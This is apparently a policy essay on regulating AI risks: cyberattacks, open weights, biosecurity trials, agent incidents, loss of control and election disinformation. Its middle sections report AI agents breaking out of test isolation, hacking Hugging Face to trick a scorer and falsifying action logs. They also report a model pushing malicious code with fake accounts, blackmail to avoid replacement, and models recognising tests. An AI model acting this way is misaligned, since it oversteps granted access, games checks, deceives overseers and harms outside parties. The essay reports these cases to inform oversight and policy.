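AI models that can find software flaws for attackers can also help the software's owners find them first. When the NCSC launched its annual review in early November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the makers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Once a flaw is fixed and everyone has installed the update, attackers can't use it again, even with a better model.

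The hard part is getting everyone to install the fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for flaws that AI has uncovered (reported by The Record). A software company can fix a flaw in a day, but a hospital may have to test the update on machines that keep patients alive, and some old equipment never gets updates. An attacker loses nothing if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a company that lets an agent act freely on its own network may shut down its business. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but that there is still much they can do.

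For these reasons David Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. This seems right. Defenders should do better later, when companies can check new software with AI before they sell it. But attackers could do a lot of damage before then, which is a good reason to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### What open weights do to a rule for developers

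The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to attack software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. Open models and illegal resale require different remedies.

Developers can act against resold access by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that serve dozens of strangers, and a law could require these checks. The work is slow, and after Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya case in May, the operator was back within days. But each ban makes things harder for the operator, and vetting users of the most dangerous abilities would make them harder still.

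Developers cannot cut off people who misuse a model with open weights, so they have to act before publication, by testing the model, leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, or deciding not to publish. A legislature cannot require this of a laboratory abroad, and the best open models are Chinese, so even a well-designed rule for American or European developers would mostly just delay the danger. If open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, criminals will be able to run a model like Mythos on their own computers by about the spring of 2027.

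A year helps defenders more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a year is long enough to repair many of the flaws that a new model can find. Open models help with the repairs, because a volunteer who maintains free software can check it without paying for a frontier model. A vaccine factory or a worldwide system for screening DNA orders takes longer to build, and no one can send out an update that makes people immune to a new virus. Open weights therefore weaken rules about biological misuse the most, and mistakes there would also be the hardest to undo. This is a reason to test open models for dangerous biological abilities before release. It does not justify a general ban on open weights, which would take useful tools from defenders and leave foreign models available.

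### What would settle the dispute

Researchers should repeat the biology laboratory trial with current models and many more people. They would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. If AI raised the success rate to 20% or more, it would be very hard to justify keeping safeguards optional. If a trial of that size ruled out even a doubling, the case for concentrating on DNA screening and vaccines would be much stronger, at least until the next generation of models. Trained biologists need a separate trial, because the suspicious cases of 2026 involved experts, and results from students would not apply to them.

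The same design would work for chemistry, using a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a dangerous one. So little is known about how much AI adds to chemical attacks that even a small trial would be useful.

Nobody seriously doubts any more that the best models can break into a computer network, but people disagree about whether good ordinary security is enough to stop them. AISI could test this by repeating its simulations with a competent security team on duty, and governments could compare break-ins at organisations that install updates within days with those at organisations that take months. If the well-run organisations stay safe, the money should go mainly into bringing the others up to their standard. If the models still get in, especially through previously unknown flaws, holding back the most capable ones until defenders have caught up would be justified.

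## Whether AI agents can cause large accidents or escape control

AI systems can cause harm even when nobody intends it. People who worry about this usually have one of three things in mind. A system may make a mistake, such as getting a drug dose wrong. An agent may do something its instructions did not allow, such as breaking into a computer to finish a task. Or AI systems may permanently escape human control. Mistakes happen every day, and agents repeatedly overstepped their instructions in 2026, but no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control.

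### Ordinary mistakes on a large scale

Most AI mistakes stay small, because someone notices or because a wrong answer affects only one customer. A mistake can become large if many organisations run copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If their systems are unrelated, about one hospital fails each day and its neighbours can help. If they all use one model, and the same problem, such as an unfamiliar drug name, makes it fail everywhere, all 1,000 fail together about once in three years. The second case is a national emergency, but a regulator who looked only at error rates would miss the difference, because the average number of failures is the same.

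Links between critical systems can also spread a failure. A power cut can shut down phone masts, which stops card payments and prevents people from buying fuel. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Automated systems can also trigger one another. On 6 May 2010 trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before prices recovered most of the loss.

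Neither case involved general-purpose AI, and no known civilian accident involving it has been as large. The remedies were fairly ordinary, such as releasing updates in stages and pausing trade in a share whose price moves too fast. Most of these precautions fall to whoever uses the system, which is a reason to regulate how AI is used. But a hospital cannot see how many others depend on the same model, so a government would have to collect that information.

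### The Minab school strike

The deadliest event that critics have linked to AI is a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven, a military system built by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

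Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is unknown whether software proposed the school as a target, whether Claude was involved, and how carefully anyone checked. A thousand strikes in a day is one every minute and a half, but people might have studied each target for an hour or only glanced at it, depending on how many of them were checking. If the target list was out of date, the strike might have happened even without AI, but using AI may have left less time to catch the error.

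Most AI laws would not apply to the strike in any case. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Whatever the investigation finds, the strike is a weak argument for or against those laws, but it is a good reason to ask whether the exemptions are too wide.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

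In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, published a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

The most serious known case followed in July. OpenAI was testing its models, with safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that included 198 none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform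 developers use to share models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had also gained the ability to change the company's private source code, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Many companies download those files, so a tampered model could have spread the damage to businesses that the agents had never attacked.

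The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it.

Detection was slow. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in a day later.

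Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left a real one open. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

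In July, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of an AISI hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, running commands on somebody else's server and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live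 web access for its internal evaluations.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. No investigator spent time on the tip, but a more plausible one might have led detectives to pursue an innocent person.

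None of these incidents came anywhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They happened in tests or internal use, several with safeguards switched off, so they do not show how often customers' agents misbehave. But the companies found many of them only by searching old records, and few customers keep such records or search them.

### Why agents do this, and how it could get worse

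Anthropic says that most of its October cases were forms of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Training seems to encourage this, because developers reward models for completing tasks, which rewards cheating when a task is impossible or easy to cheat at. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ExploitGym exercises that no model had solved.

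Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training is one cause of such behaviour, which is fairly hopeful because developers can repair flawed tasks. But when Anthropic reviewed its own training tasks last spring, it flagged more than 10% of them.

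A large accident would need an agent with a task it cannot finish, access to something important, and no supervision. For example, an agent that must keep a factory supplied with power might override a limit that protects the rest of the grid. Running many copies of an agent increases the risk. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, although agents realised that it was outside their task and unethical. If a company uses one copy of a model to supervise another, both may make the same bad decision.

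Developers can contain their own tests and fix the training tasks, but the businesses that deploy agents decide what the agents can access. A supermarket can let an agent order stock without letting it change the payroll.

### Lasting loss of control

An agent that exceeds its instructions is still under control if someone can stop it, as OpenAI could with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack faded on 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests on 19 July. To escape permanently, AI systems would have to keep running against their operators' wishes, obtain computing power, and survive every later attempt to switch them off. Alternatively, people might come to depend on them so heavily that nobody would dare to switch them off.

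The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument for such an outcome in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each step would happen by 2070, given that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building AI that plans and outperforms people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
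| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The result depends heavily on the two 40% figures. If both were 80%, it would be about 21%, and if both were 10%, about 0.3%. People who agree about most of the argument can therefore reach very different conclusions.

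The events of 2026 bear most directly on the third step. Companies built capable, commercially attractive models that took access nobody had granted. The agents divided up work and then, from 13 to 19 July, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. In every case they saw, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but a false record misleads a human investigator just as well.

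There is less evidence for the fifth step. The agents were pursuing a better test score, which is very different from trying to outlast their developer. They interfered with each other, and most of the damage took a few days to repair. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company has missed severe, pervasive flaws of this kind in its models. The report also lists ways this judgement could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

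AI agents may also be getting harder for people to oversee. Developers commonly have one AI system read another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI tests suggesting that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

### When a model recognises a test

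The newest models seem to behave better. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2, when tested in a deliberately weakened environment, used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

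Suppose a model would misuse a password in one real task out of ten, but never in a task it identifies as a test. If it identifies none of 100 tests, they should reveal about ten misuses, and the chance of seeing none is almost zero. If it identifies 96 of them, only the other four can reveal misuse, and there is a 66% chance that all four will look clean and an inspector would pass a dangerous model.

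But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which counts only cases where the model's internal activity links the recognition to a choice it makes. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which a regulator would need to know.

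An AI agent that believes it is in a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour. In AISI's hacking exercise, by contrast, believing that the people were simulated seems to have made Mythos 5 more willing to attack them.

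Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that belief by re-running the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They conclude that bad behaviour in a test is important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly convinces itself that its victims are not real is dangerous outside tests too. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because the model may have recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in this exercise for that reason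 or because of improved training.

### Estimates of extinction risk

The largest survey of experts is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked another randomly chosen group about the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Many of the answers were evidently rough guesses that shifted with the wording.

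In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method with 169 people, including AI specialists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term political questions. Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. The AI specialists' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and the debate did little to narrow the gap. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025. This gives some reason to doubt the lower extinction estimate, although skill at mathematics doesn't show that an AI would try to destroy humanity or be able to.

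Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They regard the forecasts as feelings expressed as numbers, because there are no past cases to count and no theory like the one that lets an astronomer calculate an asteroid's path. The figure of 0.38% is certainly more precise than the evidence allows.

The usual reply, which is correct, is that refusing to give a number does not remove the risk. As Posner's method implies, a government that does nothing is treating the risk as small. Even the superforecasters' figure implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. But this does not show which policy to choose. Sealing test environments and keeping logs that agents cannot alter would be worthwhile after 2026 even if the chance of extinction were zero. Caps on self-improvement are far more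 burdensome, and the case for them depends much more on one's estimate of the risk.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would run the same model on the same tasks and change only whether it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can try this by reducing the internal activity associated with that recognition, or by building tests from real work. The improvement would be real if Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in about 3% of scenarios. If the figure rose to 30%, regulators should give very little weight to a test that finds no misbehaviour.

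When companies report an incident, they should also publish how many comparable runs they searched, and let outsiders check. Without that figure, a company that looks harder for misbehaviour appears to have more dangerous models. If the rate of incidents per run fell steadily as developers fixed their training tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that misbehaviour is an engineering problem would look much stronger. Assessing Minab would require the Pentagon to release its findings and the system's logs.

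Lasting loss of control is harder to test. Researchers could put agents in a sealed network and see whether they can keep themselves running while a skilled team tries to shut them down. If the agents succeeded, leaving containment to voluntary practice would be very hard to defend. Failure would be reassuring about those agents but would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about much stronger systems.

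## Whether disinformation and fake images justify limits on AI

Disinformation is false material spread to deceive people. To change an election, someone has to make it and get it to voters, the voters have to believe it, and some of them have to vote differently as a result. AI has made disinformation far cheaper to produce, and large experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation, but nobody has shown that it has changed the result of an election.

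Other fakes cause harm earlier in this sequence. A scammer using a cloned voice has to convince only one person. A fake nude photograph humiliates its subject even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Making and spreading fakes

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Some showed events that never happened. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, calls Jesus Christ "a radical feminist".

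Any count of political ads that use AI is rough. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its researchers find these ads by following news reports and looking for disclaimers and AI visuals. They miss less obvious uses, and their list includes ads that AI merely enhanced.

Foreign governments can also make fakes cheaply. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, until OpenAI stopped them. AI wrote the stories, but the operatives still needed editors to publish them. AI can also help a little with spreading fakes. In *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quotes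 the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who points out that propagandists can keep altering a post until some versions get past the moderators.

The low cost of making fakes with AI matters less than it might seem, because crude fakes already worked. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral in that year's British, French and European elections, and no sign that they had affected the results.

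### What a persuasive chatbot can do

The best evidence on whether AI can change people's beliefs comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot that tries to persuade them. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points on average towards the chatbot's side. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

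Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Using ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more, and made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A law that covered only models above a compute threshold would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

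The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts, or what looked like facts. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But a model told to invent information was no more convincing than one told to use facts, so the errors look like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. A ban on false statements would therefore leave the chatbots with most of their power to persuade.

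It is harder to change people's minds about real candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in three countries. Among 2,306 Americans, a short conversation about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this shift remained more than a month later. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten people there changed their stated vote (The Star's *Studies* (2025)). When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers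 had instructed them to stick to the facts.

By comparison, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The comparison is rough because a three-point shift on a preference scale usually doesn't change a person's vote.

In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. This suggests that AI won by supplying more information rather than by arguing better.

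*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour of 14,779 people. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Campaigns may therefore find AI more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents, although the effect may not extend to voting, which takes more effort than signing a petition.

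### Why the effect may not reach an election

In all these experiments the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

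The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would make a difference of 1 percentage point and the single conversation 21. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. The others mostly got a passing remark. Users still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

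This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of votes by editing a chatbot's instructions. It does not rule out a small effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the hypothetical vote runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points, and many elections are decided by less than 3.7 points. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

Exposure to political chatbots may grow too. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. If those conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had 50 conversations in a month would have more than a one in five chance of discussing the election at least once. In a survey reported by Xinhua, a fifth of voters planned to use AI to look into a race.

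A large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an election. Suppose 2% of voters have a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and it changes the votes of 20% of them, or 0.4% of the electorate. If only a third of that change lasts until election day, it is 0.13%, or about 1,300 votes in every million. The other side may also be running a chatbot, which could offset some of those votes.

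Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) both concluded that AI ads had made little difference in the midterms. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country and won. This is weak evidence, because there was no control group and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. Most of the AI ads also supported a party that did badly across the country. The midterms make it unlikely that fake ads have dramatic power, but they provide little evidence about chatbots, which persuade through conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, though Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found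 no clear advantage for interaction.

The experts CNA consulted thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and a loss of trust. If voters know that any video could be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. In experiments with about 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians gained support by calling a true scandal fake when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. They ran the experiments before convincing fake videos were common, so somebody should repeat them.

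### Cloned voices and fraud

Fraud is much easier to document, because the victim can say how much money is missing. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. In 2025 the FBI's internet crime centre received about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all the losses reported to it. The true figure could be much higher, because many victims never report a fraud or don't realise that the voice was artificial. Bengio and colleagues consider these crimes well documented but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

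Existing law covers much of the disinformation made with AI, though imperfectly. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million under rules against disguising the origin of a call. It also ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls applies to AI voices. However, a jury later acquitted the consultant of state criminal charges.

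Prevention is the weak point. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of six voice-cloning services had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Requiring such a check would cost little and would stop careless or lazy criminals, but not those who run an open model at home. Banks can stop some of the remaining fraud by delaying suspicious payments. British banks have had a reason to do so since October 2024, when they became responsible for reimbursing most victims who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000.

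### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI added considerably to the danger of fake sexual images. The harm grew quickly from late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group could not tell who had consented, so the number of victims is unknown. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then, after governments in several countries protested, said it would block such edits of real people.

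Surveys suggest that the problem is much wider than one chatbot. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 young Americans by the child-safety group Thorn, one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. UNICEF estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in eleven countries had been victims of such images within a year.

Congress had acted before the scandal. The Take It Down Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, and it treats AI fakes like real photographs. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

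Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the removal rule invites abuse. Someone who dislikes a lawful picture could report it, and a platform with two days to decide may simply delete it. The Act has no specific penalty for false reports and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Congress could add such a penalty and a right of appeal without making victims wait longer.

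The Act also does not restrict the makers of the tools. A company can sell an app that undresses people in photographs, and a customer who makes such an image of an adult breaks this law only by sharing it or threatening to. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying". The ban covers systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems whose providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such output, so it can apply to a general image generator such as Grok. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban should make these apps harder to find for teenagers without technical skill, though it will not remove open image models from people's laptops.

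Legislators could act quickly against fake intimate images because they did not have to predict the harm. The victim can show the image, nobody needs to prove that viewers believed it, and hardly anyone defends the right to publish it. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent, partly because such images are a private matter and contribute nothing to public debate.

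### Why California lost in court

In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes. One required large platforms to block or label them around elections. The other let anyone who received such a deepfake sue the person who had distributed it. X, the satirical website Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws.

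Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law on distributors violated the First Amendment. American courts do not deny a statement protection merely because it is false, and they give political speech the strongest protection. A state that restricts speech because of its content must show that it has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive means.

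California had a serious reason for its law, but the law was too broad. It applied to content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, which most political satire aims to do, and it did not require proof that anyone had been deceived or harmed. It also required parody to carry a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's case. Mendez thought people could answer a fake with more speech and candidates could still sue for defamation.

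This reasoning overlooks timing, since a defamation case takes years and a fake released the night before an election leaves no time for a reply. But the judge was right that the law would have given politicians a tool for suppressing mockery of themselves shortly before a vote, and the state could not show that fakes had changed any result. A narrower law against knowingly giving voters false information about when, where or how to vote would have a much better chance in court. Congress has not legislated on AI in campaigns (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), so the rules differ from state to state. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many AI ads carried no disclosure.

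### Labels and watermarks

Labels restrict speech less than bans do, and the EU has made them compulsory. Since August 2026 its AI Act has required companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Companies had until December to do this for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though for satire and art a discreet notice is enough. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it.

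A developer can attach a record of an image's origin to the file, or hide a faint pattern, called a watermark, in the image itself. The record is easily lost. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video containing such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial. Watermarks are harder to lose, but determined users can often remove them, and the owner of an open model can switch them off. Because propagandists will remove the marks and honest users will not, viewers may come to trust unmarked fakes more. Viewers cannot yet rely on chatbots to detect fakes instead. When Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

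Even a label that everyone sees may not reduce the influence of AI-generated content. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people believed the label saying that AI was the author, but it did not make the arguments less persuasive. The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments also changed people's minds, even though they knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Labels are still worth having because they tell people what they are looking at and help journalists trace fakes, but they do not lessen the suffering of someone depicted in a fake sexual image.

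### What would justify going further on political content

The evidence so far supports narrow laws against impersonating election officials or misleading people about how to vote. It also supports independent audits of the main chatbots. Auditors can ask a chatbot the same political questions every week to see whether its answers begin to favour one side. Grok's did in May 2025, when it started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. An audit does not restrict citizens' speech. The EU's Code of Practice already makes developers assess harmful manipulation.

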